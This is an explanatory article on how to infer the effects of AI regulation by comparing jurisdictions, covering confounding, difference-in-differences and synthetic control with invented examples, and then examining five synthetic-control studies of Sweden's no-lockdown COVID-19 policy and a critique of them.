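# Inferring the effects of AI governance regimes by comparing jurisdictions

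## What a comparison between jurisdictions has to show

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in different ways. The European Union has one comprehensive law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and puts duties on others according to their risk. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute; federal agencies apply older laws to AI, and the states add their own. China issues narrower binding regulations one at a time, while Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks. People compare jurisdictions with different approaches and treat differences in investment, use or harm as evidence about which rules work better. Economists and epidemiologists have long made such comparisons for other policies and have developed methods for making them with some care.

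The most familiar comparison in AI is the claim that Europe trails America because of its rules. Bolt (2026), writing for the conservative site Townhall, pairs the lag with the rules in the headline *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry — but Plenty of New AI Rules*. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* bases the same claim on a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not.

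*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in early 2026 and found that 43% of Americans used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% in six European countries. For that 11-point difference to measure the effect of the rules, European workers under American rules would have to use generative AI as much as Americans do. Nobody can observe that, and there are reasons to doubt it. The United States also leads countries outside the EU in AI investment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) puts US private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU and regulates AI through its existing sectoral regulators.

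Europe's own leaders name causes other than regulation for its innovation gap. When they met in Dublin in November 2026 to discuss AI, they asked mostly for money and computing power. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, plans seven AI "gigafactories" at around €30 billion. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that delaying the AI Act would not give Europe the scale, capital or technological autonomy it lacks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks it too simple to blame the gap on Europe's data protection or digital markets laws. These are opinions, and politicians have their own reasons to prefer an explanation that justifies spending. But a comparison between jurisdictions still has to address these alternatives before attributing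 the gap to regulation.

### Which effect, compared with what

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same place and period under a different policy. The counterfactual never occurs, so every estimate of an effect contains a guess about it. The methods below are ways of making that guess.

A comparison has to describe each jurisdiction's regime, which here means both its AI rules and how officials enforce them. Enforcement can matter as much as the rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The EU and the UK have broadly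 similar data protection laws, so comparing only the statutes would not explain the difference. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how the law applies to language models.

The United States also has AI rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. A comparison of Europe with the United States therefore doesn't show how having AI rules differs from having none.

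An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to find: the effect of which rule, compared with what, on which outcome, over which period. "The effect of the AI Act" sounds like an estimand, but it could mean any of these:

- The effect of the Act's bans on the practices they forbid. These have applied since February 2025.
- The effect of the duties on makers of general-purpose models on when, or whether, those companies release models in Europe. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.
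- The effect of the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* gives August 2026 as the original date and describes a proposal to move it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU has since adopted the postponement. Anything that these duties have done so far, they have done through people's expectations.
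- The effect of the whole Act compared with no Act, or with an American mixture of state laws and federal agencies, or with a voluntary code. These have three different counterfactuals and could have three different answers.

A finding about one quantity is easily mistaken for a finding about another. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reported the GovAI count as showing that data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had left 11% of advanced releases delayed or blocked. GovAI counted releases, not adoption, and a firm may keep using last year's model while it waits for a delayed one. The 11% also covers delays from every cause, not only data protection rules. Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK together, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, and it found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused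 any.

### How a gap can appear without the policy

A confounder is something that influences both the policy and the outcome, and so creates a gap that the policy did not cause. Wealth is an obvious candidate, since richer countries tend to take up new technologies earlier and may also have more capacity to regulate. Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in AI use between American and European workers such background differences explain. Differences in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 55% of the gap on average, and for all of it in Sweden, which is subject to the AI Act like every other EU member. When they added whether employers encouraged their workers to use AI, they could account for nearly the whole gap.

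The rules could still have an effect. Suppose a European employer says nothing about AI because its lawyers are worried about data protection. Then the rules work through the employer's silence, and an analyst who adjusts for encouragement removes part of the effect they want to measure. Bick and colleagues say their evidence is correlational, but they do show that the raw 11-point difference can't simply be attributed to the AI Act.

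Causation can also run backwards, from the outcome to the policy. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one. Observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and to a federal executive order against "onerous" state laws, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). If legislatures loosen their rules where the local industry is struggling, loose rules will coincide with weak industries, and a careless analyst will blame the loosening. The same error can make regulation look more effective than it is. If a state passes a law against AI voice scams after an unusually bad year for them, the next year will probably be closer to normal with or without the law.

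A comparison also has to show that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. Such comparisons cover few jurisdictions, and often fewer independent ones than it seems. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, related an index of AI hiring to employment growth in 24 to 27 European countries. Most of the signal came from two or three countries, so one of their main analyses had the statistical strength of about 2.3 independent countries. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 4.5 times the size of the one it estimated. More years of data from the same countries would not have helped. Investment figures have a similar weakness, because very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. A founder might choose Paris over San Francisco for family reasons, and the deal would still change the national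 totals.

Bertamini and colleagues also warn about outcomes measured as shares. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the share of comparisons involving Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4% over the summer of 2024. With the set of opponents and the mix of Claude models held fixed, Claude's win rate hardly changed. The share fell because new models had entered and taken up the comparisons. Similarly, Europe's share of world AI investment can fall while investment in Europe grows, if investment elsewhere grows faster.

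### Difference-in-differences

Some confounders stay put. Comparing American states, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions political culture, media markets and the quality of candidates, which could influence both a state's laws and its candidates' use of AI. If such differences are constant over time, an analyst can remove them by comparing changes instead of levels. That is the idea of difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the treated place (the one with the policy) and subtracts the change in the comparison place over the same period:

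$$\hat{\tau} = (Y_{\text{treated, after}} - Y_{\text{treated, before}}) - (Y_{\text{comparison, after}} - Y_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated effect on the treated place.

In an invented example, Arland brings in an AI law at the start of 2025 and Belland does not. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of firms using AI rises from 20% to 30% in Arland and from 30% to 45% in Belland. In the usual comparison, which uses only the 2026 figures, Arland is 15 percentage points behind, but it was already 10 points behind before the law. Subtracting Belland's gain from Arland's gives (30 − 20) − (45 − 30) = −5, so the law appears to have reduced AI use in Arland by 5 points. This assumes that without the law Arland would have gained 15 points, as Belland did, and reached 35% instead of 30%.

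The comparison relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both jurisdictions would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Their starting levels can differ by any amount, but nothing other than the policy can make one change faster than the other.

The estimate depends on whether "the same amount" is measured in percentage points or in proportional terms. Between 2024 and 2026, use grew by half in both countries, from 20% to 30% in Arland and from 30% to 45% in Belland. If use would have grown at the same proportional rate in both countries without the law, Arland would have reached 30% anyway, and the law had no effect. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, and that in most applications the estimate depends on the choice of scale. *Applied Causal Inference Powered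 by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, gives the same warning about wages and the logarithm of wages. Data from two countries at two dates cannot show whether points or ratios are the right scale.

Earlier figures help a little. Here are two possible histories for Belland, with everything from 2024 onwards left as it was.

| Share of firms using AI (%) | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland (law from 2025) | 12 | 20 | 30 |
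| Belland, first history | 22 | 30 | 45 |
| Belland, second history | 12 | 30 | 45 |

In the first history, both countries gained 8 points between 2022 and 2024. Because they were moving in parallel, in points, before the law, −5 looks like a reasonable estimate of its effect. In the second, Arland gained 8 points and Belland gained 18, so Belland was already pulling ahead by 10 points every two years. After the law, it pulled ahead by only 5. If the old difference in pace would have continued, Arland would have gained 5 points without the law and ended at 25%. It ended at 30%, so the law now seems to have added 5 points. The estimate changes sign even though the two histories differ only in Belland's growth before Arland had a law.

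The +5 estimate assumes that Belland's lead in pace would have continued unchanged, but new technologies rarely spread in a straight line. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more cautious approach, which assumes only that the departure from parallel trends after the policy was no larger than the largest one before it. In the second history the earlier departure was 10 points, so under this assumption the six numbers support only a wide range for the effect, from −15 to +5.

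Roth and colleagues also caution against relying much on similar trends before the policy. Tests often have little power to detect a difference in those trends, and proceeding with a study only when the test finds none can itself distort the results. Even matching earlier trends cannot establish the parallel trends assumption, because it concerns what would have happened in the treated place after the policy's start date if the policy had not been adopted. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable for this reason.

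There is reason to doubt that AI adoption would rise by the same number of points in different jurisdictions if their rules were the same. Among the European countries that Bick and colleagues tracked, those with an early lead in firms' use of AI tended to pull further ahead, and the standard deviation of national rates rose from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in early 2025. Most of those countries share the same EU law. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, workers' use rose by 3.6 points in the US and by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Because countries with higher adoption have tended to gain more points even under the same rules, a difference-in-differences in points that uses the US as the comparison would tend to find harm from European rules even if they had no effect.

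Places also choose their policies, which brings back the problem of reverse causation. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the method still works. The more freely a place's choice may depend on its circumstances, the more an analyst must assume about how the outcome would have moved over time. If a legislature acts on a permanent feature of its economy, the comparison has little bias, because subtraction removes the feature's effect. But if it acts because it expects its AI sector to fall behind, its choice depends on the trend that the method needs to be parallel.

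*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) states two further conditions for the formula. The policy must not change behaviour before it begins, and one place's outcome must not depend on another's policy. The first condition is a serious concern for a law with a timetable as long as the AI Act's. If some of Arland's firms had held off in 2024 because they saw the law coming, and use would otherwise have been 22%, the relevant change would be 8 points and the effect would be −7 points instead of the −5 the formula gave. The second condition fails whenever a company redesigns a product for every market to satisfy one regulator.

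### Synthetic control

Belland was a poor match for Arland in the second history, and there may be no single country that is a good one. Synthetic control builds a comparison out of several. The analyst starts with a donor pool, the places without the policy that could plausibly stand in for the treated one. Each donor gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the donors' weighted average follow the treated place as closely as possible *before* the policy. The analyst then keeps those weights fixed, continues the average past the start date, and estimates the effect as the gap between the real place and the synthetic one.

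Suppose Arland's donor pool has ten countries, and the search gives nonzero weight to only two of them, Cadia and Dorn.

| Share of firms using AI (%) | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Cadia (weight 0.6) | 4 | 10 | 18 | 29 |
| Dorn (weight 0.4) | 9 | 15 | 23 | 39 |
| Synthetic Arland | 6 | 12 | 20 | 33 |

The synthetic country matches Arland exactly at all three dates before the law. In 2026 its value is 0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 39 = 33, so the estimated effect is −3. Real fits are usually less exact. When the fit before the policy is bad, a gap afterwards is weak evidence of an effect, because the two already differed.

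A good fit over a long period is some evidence that the donors respond to the same forces as the treated place, but it doesn't rule out a later shock to only one of them, such as a recession in Dorn. Some places cannot be matched at all. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so no mix of other countries could have matched American private AI investment in 2024, when it was more than ten times China's. The AI Act binds all 27 EU members, so none of them can serve as an untreated donor for another.

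Is −3 a large gap? Random variation would produce some gap in 2026 even if the law had done nothing. A placebo test estimates how large. The analyst pretends that each of the ten donors passed the law in 2025, builds a synthetic version of each from the remaining donors, and records its gap in 2026. None of these countries had a law, so their gaps show what the method produces when there is no effect to find. Then the analyst ranks all eleven gaps by size. If Arland's is the fourth largest, a gap at least that big turned up in 4 cases out of 11, or 36%, and the −3 is unremarkable. If it is the largest, the figure is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Ten donors can never give a stronger result than that, however disastrous the law. To reach the conventional 1 in 20, an analyst needs at least nineteen. (Donors with a bad fit before 2025 will show big gaps afterwards for no interesting reason, so analysts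 often divide each gap by the size of the earlier misfit before they rank.)

Reading the rank as a probability assumes that any of the eleven jurisdictions was equally likely to adopt the law. Bertamini and colleagues describe procedures of this kind as trading the usual statistical theory for that assumption. The assumption is weak wherever countries regulate because of how their AI industry is doing.

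A placebo test can also use an earlier period. Bick and colleagues found that European industries with higher AI adoption in 2025 had faster productivity growth between 2022 and 2024. They then ran the same regression on growth between 2015 and 2019, before the tools in question existed. The coefficient was 0.025, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.259 for the later period. An equally large early coefficient would have meant that these industries grew faster regardless of AI. The result makes that explanation less likely, but the test would not detect a confounder that first appeared after 2019.

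### Why the pandemic is a useful comparison

Researchers used these methods heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 most of the world's governments met the same new virus within a few weeks of each other and responded differently; Sweden, for instance, kept much more open than its neighbours. Cases and deaths were reported daily, so researchers could estimate effects within months, and others could criticise those estimates just as quickly. Many governments are responding to AI too, but AI systems change quickly, and their use and harms are hard to measure. The coronavirus did mutate, but it was nearly the same everywhere in the first wave, and although countries counted deaths differently, a death was the same kind of event in each of them. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a figure that the cost of querying an AI system at a fixed level of performance fell more than 280-fold in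 about two years, so a rule written for one year's systems governs quite different ones by the time it applies. Estimates of AI use also vary widely. When the US Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025 to cover any business function, 17% of firms reported using AI, half of the 34% that Bick and colleagues had projected from the relationship in the European survey. There are few agreed measures of the harms that AI rules are supposed to prevent, and nothing like a daily count.

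## Sweden and its neighbours in 2020

In March 2020 almost every government in western Europe ordered shops, restaurants or workplaces to close, and several ordered people to stay at home. Sweden's authorities relied mostly on advice. They banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to retirement homes, but only advised people to avoid unnecessary travel and social events, to stay at home if they had symptoms, and to avoid social contact if they were over 70. Most schools, bars and restaurants stayed open, with table service and limits on numbers, according to *What a doppelganger Sweden teaches us about their COVID-19 strategy* (2020), a University of New South Wales article about the work of its economist Stanley Cho.

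Sweden did have a policy. *The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) compares countries on a stringency index, a single score for how strict their measures were. Sweden averaged 42 between mid-March and mid-May, while Finland averaged 56, Norway 66, Denmark 70 and France 90 during their lockdowns. By this measure, Sweden was closer to Finland than Finland was to France.

Both sides of the lockdown debate cite Sweden, because its record looks different depending on the period measured. The Danish economist Jonas Herby reports in *Don't Jump to Faulty Conclusions* (2024) that Sweden's COVID-19 death rate in the first wave was about five times Denmark's, which was about double Norway's or Finland's. Supporters of lockdowns cite that gap, while opponents cite Sweden's total for 2020 and 2021, which was low by European standards. According to UNSW, Australians argued about Sweden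 whenever their own governments announced new restrictions. In a Boston Review exchange, Macedo and Lee, who found no benefit from stricter measures in US states, cited a European comparison that included Sweden's refusal to lock down.

Sweden is a useful case for economists partly because its choice does not seem to have depended much on how its epidemic was going, so reverse causation is less of a worry than usual. Herby (2026), in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, notes that the constitution stopped ministers from overruling the Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, opposed a mandatory lockdown. Governments elsewhere, according to research that Herby cites, copied their neighbours more than they responded to the severity of their own outbreaks. The Nordic countries also resemble each other in wealth, health care and institutions,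 and they recorded the virus at about the same time. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, Norway confirmed its 100th case on 4 March, Sweden on 6 March, Denmark on 9 March and Finland on 12 March.

### Five synthetic Swedens

Five teams have used synthetic control to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden. The method normally builds an untreated version of a treated place. Here the teams built synthetic Sweden from countries that locked down, so it represents Sweden with a lockdown, and the "treatment" is not having one.

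Born and colleagues aligned countries by the stage of their epidemics instead of by calendar date. Day 1 is the day a country passed one confirmed infection per million people. No country in their donor pool locked down within 13 days of that point, so they matched Sweden on the logarithm of infections on each of those 13 days, and on population, the share of people over 65 and the share living in cities. The resulting weights were 30% for Denmark, 26% for the Netherlands, 25% for Finland, 15% for Norway and 4% for Spain. The equivalent lockdown in Sweden would have run for nine weeks from 15 March.

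Cho (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of nonpharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 outbreak*, had used a similar design with a larger donor pool. Conyon and Thomsen (2021) did the same for cases and deaths per million in their working paper *COVID-19 in Scandinavia*. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, applied the design to eight indicators, partly to find out why Cho and Born and colleagues had found such slow effects. Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023), in *The unseen toll*, used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected for the time of year. Because countries were counting deaths long before the pandemic, they could match Sweden to other countries over months instead of days.

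| Study | Donor pool | Data before the policy | Outcome | Estimated effect | Test of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | 30 European countries | 25 days | Confirmed cases; excess deaths | Lockdown: about 75% fewer cases after 100 days, excess mortality 25 points lower | Placebo test on cases, p = 0.097 |
| Born and colleagues | 13 western European countries | 13 days | Confirmed infections; recorded COVID-19 deaths | Lockdown: 75% fewer infections and 38% fewer deaths by 1 September | Placebo test, Sweden most extreme of 14; no p-value |
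| Conyon and Thomsen | 15 European countries | 24 days | Confirmed cases; recorded deaths | Sweden's deaths 160–200% above synthetic Sweden's after 100–180 days | None |
| Latour and colleagues | 11 European countries | 15 days | Eight indicators, including the share of tests that were positive | Lockdown: 61% fewer infections by 17 May, 40% fewer deaths | None |
| Ege and colleagues | 29 countries, mostly European | About 20 weeks | Excess deaths | Lockdown: about 3,420 fewer deaths on average over the period, 4,411 at the peak | Placebo test, 5 in 30 by Herby's count |

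(Herby's critique is the source for most of the entries on Cho, Conyon and Thomsen, and Latour and colleagues.)

All five estimates favour the lockdown, but they are not independent, because Sweden is the treated country in every one. In the four studies whose main weights Herby lists, Denmark, Finland and Norway together make up between 53% and 80% of synthetic Sweden, so each of these studies is largely a comparison of Sweden with its neighbours.

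The size of the effect is also much less stable than its direction. Born and colleagues built one synthetic Sweden by matching infections and another, more than half of it Belgium, by matching deaths. With the first, they estimated that a lockdown would have cut infections by 75% and deaths by 48%; with the second, the cuts were 27% and 38%. Their headline figures of 75% and 38% take one number from each. Leaving out a single donor country also changes the first version's estimated cut in deaths, from 48% to 26% without the Netherlands or 82% without Finland.

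These studies estimate the effect of compulsion on top of voluntary caution. In an earlier summary of their work on VoxEU, Born and colleagues used Google's location data to show that Swedes began to travel less and stay at home more about ten days before the assumed lockdown date, though the change was smaller than in the donor countries. Some studies, including a well-known model of eleven European countries by Flaxman and colleagues, attribute such changes to government measures. Born and colleagues also admit that Swedes may have been careful partly because they saw other countries locking down. If so, there was a spillover from the donors to Sweden, and the estimates don't show what would have happened if no European country had locked down.

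None of this settles whether Sweden should have locked down. Ege and colleagues decline to recommend it because they did not count the economic and social harms. Born and colleagues estimated that a lockdown would have lowered Swedish growth by 1.6 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.7 in the second, but they left out the social and psychological harms.

### Cases, recorded deaths and excess deaths

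The number of confirmed cases depends on how many people a country tests, and Sweden tested few. According to Latour and colleagues, until 12 March 2020 it tested people who had been in high-risk places such as northern Italy and Austria. Then equipment ran short, and it tested only medical staff and patients ill enough to need hospital care. At the end of March the government announced a plan for 100,000 tests a week, but capacity grew slowly. It did not offer free tests to everyone until 4 June.

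Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus every week, and a country's testing detects 5% of them in April and 20% in June. Confirmed cases rise from 500 to 2,000 a week although the number of new infections has not changed. A few days after Sweden expanded its testing, a similar effect misled the World Health Organization into naming Sweden among 11 European countries where transmission was accelerating. The share of tests in Sweden that came back positive was starting to fall, and Sweden's Public Health Agency objected.

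In a comparison with countries that tested more steadily, this distortion would make the benefit of a lockdown seem to arrive late, because it hid Swedish infections in March and April. Latour and colleagues, who found effects within one week using several indicators, think this explains the delays of three to five weeks reported by Cho and by Born and colleagues. From June onwards, the extra tests found infections that Sweden would have missed in April, so the benefit would look too big. Cho's estimate for cases stood out from the placebo estimates only after day 100, in mid-June, and Herby points out that Swedish deaths and intensive-care admissions were falling at the time.

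Born and colleagues checked whether testing in Sweden changed relative to their synthetic control and saw no systematic change that would account for their results. This is hard to reconcile with the history of testing above. Their estimate for infections rose from 48% in the earlier version, which stopped on 17 May, to 75% in the published one, which runs to 1 September. Some of that increase could be real, and the donor weights also changed, but the published version covers the whole expansion of testing.

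Recorded COVID-19 deaths are less sensitive to testing, though testing still affects them. Belgium, France and Germany counted probable cases among their deaths, while Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain relied mainly on a positive laboratory test. Latour and colleagues considered Sweden rather generous in attributing deaths to the virus, which would make it look worse compared with the Netherlands than it was.

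Calculating excess deaths requires an estimate of how many people would have died anyway, but not the cause of each death. Ege and colleagues calculated the figure in two ways, one known to overestimate it and one known to underestimate it, and found an effect with both. Their design also accounts for a popular alternative explanation, that a mild winter had left Sweden with unusually many frail people who were likely to die soon. Between November and late March, Sweden and synthetic Sweden both recorded 14.3 fewer deaths per 100,000 than usual.

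### Herby's objections

Herby's main objection, made in 2026, is that the studies had too little data from before the policy. Four of the five had between 13 and 25 days. Born and colleagues used 16 figures (13 daily counts and three national characteristics) to choose weights for 13 countries, and with so few figures a good match can easily be luck. The daily counts were also not very informative. When Sweden passed one confirmed infection per million, it had about ten confirmed cases and was looking for the virus among travellers. Born and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that 13 days is a long time for a virus that spreads this fast. Their design assumes that infections in those days show how exposed a country was.

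With so few days, choosing a start date for the policy is also a problem. Denmark closed its public libraries and leisure facilities by 13 March, its schools by 16 March, and its bars and restaurants on 18 March. Choosing among these dates can move the start by up to five days, more than a third of a 13-day window.

A longer window does not solve this. In his 2024 preprint, Herby matched Sweden on weekly death rates going back to mid-2016 and estimated that a lockdown would have prevented about 18 deaths per 100,000 by the end of June 2020, or roughly 1,900 in all. Several placebo countries had bigger gaps, so the estimate was far from significant. The effect almost disappeared when he started the window in 2011 and returned when he started it in 2007. The donors also changed each time. The Netherlands and Canada made up two-thirds of the synthetic Sweden matched from 2016, Switzerland and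 Belgium made up about two-thirds of the 2011 version, and Denmark made up half of the 2007 version. Herby acknowledges that this happens because ordinary mortality in past years is a poor guide to where a new virus will strike. Analysts of AI rules may face a similar choice between two years of data on chatbots and twenty years of data on older software.

He also objects that some of the effects appear too soon. A fatal infection takes 26 days on average to kill, and by one estimate only 11% of those who die do so within 14 days. Yet Ege and colleagues report that Sweden and synthetic Sweden diverged immediately.

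This objection is fair but applies mainly to Ege and colleagues. Cho found a delay of about five weeks, and Born and colleagues one of three to four. Latour and colleagues found effects within a week, but according to Herby's own table they applied an 18-day lag to deaths. Even for Ege and colleagues, much of the problem comes from the assumed lockdown date. Their main version assumes that Sweden would have locked down in the week of 23 March, but by then Norway, Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which make up 65% of their synthetic Sweden, had been locked down for 5 to 10 days. Lockdowns could plausibly explain a gap in deaths that opened in early April, but hardly one that opened in the week of 23 March. Juranek and Zoutman (2021), in *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*, compared Sweden directly with Denmark and Norway. They found that hospital admissions,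 intensive-care patients and deaths followed a common trend until two to three weeks after the lockdowns, about when one would expect an effect.

The same study has another weakness, which Herby mentions only in the preprint, though it perhaps deserved more attention in his 2026 work. Ege and colleagues add up excess deaths from a starting week in autumn 2019. When Herby moved the start by one week, their main estimate fell by almost half. In their alternative version, with an earlier lockdown, the estimated effect disappeared.

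Ege and colleagues ran a placebo test on their 29 donors and concluded that a gap like Sweden's would seldom arise by chance. But Herby counted at least four donors with a gap as large as Sweden's at the end of the period. Including Sweden, that is at least 5 in 30, or 17%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Herby is right that the result is not significant, but this doesn't show that the effect was zero. Countries' death tolls differed, for reasons other than this policy, by about as much as the effect in question, which makes an effect of that size hard to detect with 30 countries. Ege and colleagues also combined synthetic control with difference-in-differences and estimated 30 deaths per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 55. The interval excludes zero, but it corresponds to anywhere from roughly 500 to 5,700 deaths in Sweden.

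Herby's text also wrongly treats Born and colleagues as having run no placebo comparison. They ran one, and Sweden's gap, relative to how well each country had matched beforehand, was by far the largest of the 14. This gives a rank-based p-value of 1 in 14, or about 7%, the lowest possible with 13 donors.

### Four Swedens

Herby's most original argument is about where the virus already was when governments acted. At the end of February 2020, there was a large, unnoticed outbreak in Alpine ski resorts. Swedish regions take their winter holiday in different weeks, from week 7 to week 10, and the Stockholm region has week 9, the last week of February. Herby cites research which found that European regions with a week 9 holiday had almost twice as many cases in March as those with a week 7 holiday. Swedes also ski in the Alps much more than their neighbours do, and arrivals by air from the Alps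 were about five times as high in Sweden as in Norway or Finland.

This early spread is a hidden confounder even if it didn't influence Sweden's policy, because when only one country has a policy, anything else unusual about that country coincides with the policy. The matching could not remove it, because unnoticed infections don't appear in case counts. By those counts Norway was ahead, reaching its 100th confirmed case two days before Sweden.

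To test the idea, Herby divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and ran a synthetic control for each. None of the four locked down, so he argues that if the missing lockdown caused the deaths, the estimated effects should be similar in size. In the 2026 article, the estimate is substantial for the week 9 group but notably smaller for the other three, where it turns negative by the end of the summer. He concludes that the estimates reflect the spread of the virus before the lockdowns, not the effect of the lockdowns.

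But a lockdown prevents deaths by preventing infections, and it can prevent more infections where more people are already infected. Suppose a lockdown would have cut deaths by 40% everywhere in Sweden, which is close to what Born and colleagues and Latour and colleagues estimate for recorded deaths. The table applies that cut to the death rates in Herby's preprint.

| Holiday week | Population (millions) | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 by end of June 2020 | Deaths per 100,000 prevented by a 40% cut |
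|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.10 | 44 | 18 |
| 8 | 3.79 | 35 | 14 |
| 9 | 3.59 | 79 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 30 | 12 |

The same lockdown with the same proportional effect would have prevented about 1.8 times as many deaths per person in the week-9 regions as in the week-7 regions, and about 2.6 times as many as in the week-10 regions. We should therefore expect unequal estimates from a lockdown that works, and such estimates alone cannot show that it would have done nothing. Herby's prediction of similar effects holds only if a lockdown prevents the same number of deaths per person wherever it applies.

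The negative estimates do not fit the claim of a 40% cut in deaths, but they are weak evidence against it. In the week-10 regions, such a cut would have prevented about 110 deaths in a population of 900,000, and ordinary fluctuations in mortality could hide a difference that small. Ege and colleagues avoided regional estimates for this reason. Herby also lacked regional figures for variables such as hospital beds, so he used the national figures for all four groups. His results also changed between versions. In the preprint, the short-run estimate for week 7 was similar to the estimate for Sweden as a whole, and the week-9 estimate was statistically significant. In the 2026 article, which describes a smaller donor pool, only the week-9 estimate stands out, and it is not significant.

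It would help to compare Sweden with places where the virus had spread equally early but the policies differed. Denmark and Belgium are rough candidates, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Many Danes also went skiing in the Alps, and Denmark, which locked down, had a fifth of Sweden's death rate. All of Belgium had its holiday in week 9, and it had one of the highest death rates in Europe in the first wave despite locking down on 18 March. Both comparisons are uncertain because nobody knows how many infections each country had when it acted.

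Herby writes that his regional analysis does not rule out that a lockdown could have reduced excess deaths in Stockholm, because the early and intense spread there may have left more for it to prevent. This is a large exception, since by his figures the week-9 regions had about a third of Sweden's population and just over half of its COVID-19 deaths up to the end of June. The Stockholm region alone had 2,110 excess deaths between March and May, according to Nordregio's *Excess mortality by region* (2022).

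A lockdown in March 2020 would probably have saved lives in Sweden by the summer, mostly around Stockholm. The five studies probably overstate how many, because their synthetic Swedens rely heavily on neighbouring countries where far fewer skiers had brought the virus home. The number is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from almost none, in one of Herby's versions, to more than 4,000.

Herby is not a neutral party. He runs a Danish institute for regulatory economics, has written a book about the Danish lockdowns, and co-wrote with Jonung and Hanke a much-disputed meta-analysis that found lockdowns had almost no effect on mortality. But his data and code are public, and his points about windows and early spread can be judged on their merits. Econ Journal Watch (2026), which published the critique, invited the researchers behind the five studies to reply. In August 2026 the issue's page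 still showed the invitation but no reply.

### Summer 2020 or the end of 2021

The main estimates in all five studies stop between June and September 2020. *The aftermath of COVID-19*, which compares excess mortality in four Nordic countries against a 2015–2019 baseline, shows how much the comparison depends on when it ends. It puts Sweden's excess mortality in 2020 far above that of Denmark, Finland and Norway, but the lowest of the four in both 2021 and 2022. Over the three years together, Sweden, Norway and Denmark had similar levels, and Finland's was twice as high.

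Forthun, Madsen, Emilsson and colleagues, in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found much the same with a different baseline and an adjustment for age and sex. Sweden had 75 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020. The other three countries had their excess deaths in 2022, with 52 per 100,000 in Denmark, 88 in Norway and 130 in Finland. The intervals around these numbers are wide, and Sweden's for 2020 runs from 29 to 122.

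Estimates of total excess deaths are also disputed. Kepp, Björk and colleagues (2022) reviewed the competing estimates for 2020 and 2021 in *Estimates of excess mortality for the five Nordic countries*. They suggested perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 excess deaths across the region, but stressed that the result is sensitive to each model's assumptions. A prominent model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was a clear outlier and probably greatly overstated the deaths in Finland and Denmark. Herby draws on this review to argue that Sweden does not stand out among its neighbours over the two years if such outliers are excluded.

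Sweden's result is therefore the worst in the region if the count stops in September 2020, but unremarkable if it stops at the end of 2021. Ege and colleagues defend stopping early because they think the comparison later stops being valid. By 19 November 2020, 20 of Sweden's 21 regions had introduced stricter local restrictions, and Swedish policy had moved closer to Norway's. Herby replies that Sweden was still much more lenient, with primary schools, gyms and shopping centres open and no curfews. He adds that the Swedish authorities designed their strategy for the long run because they feared that people would tire of strict rules and more would die later.

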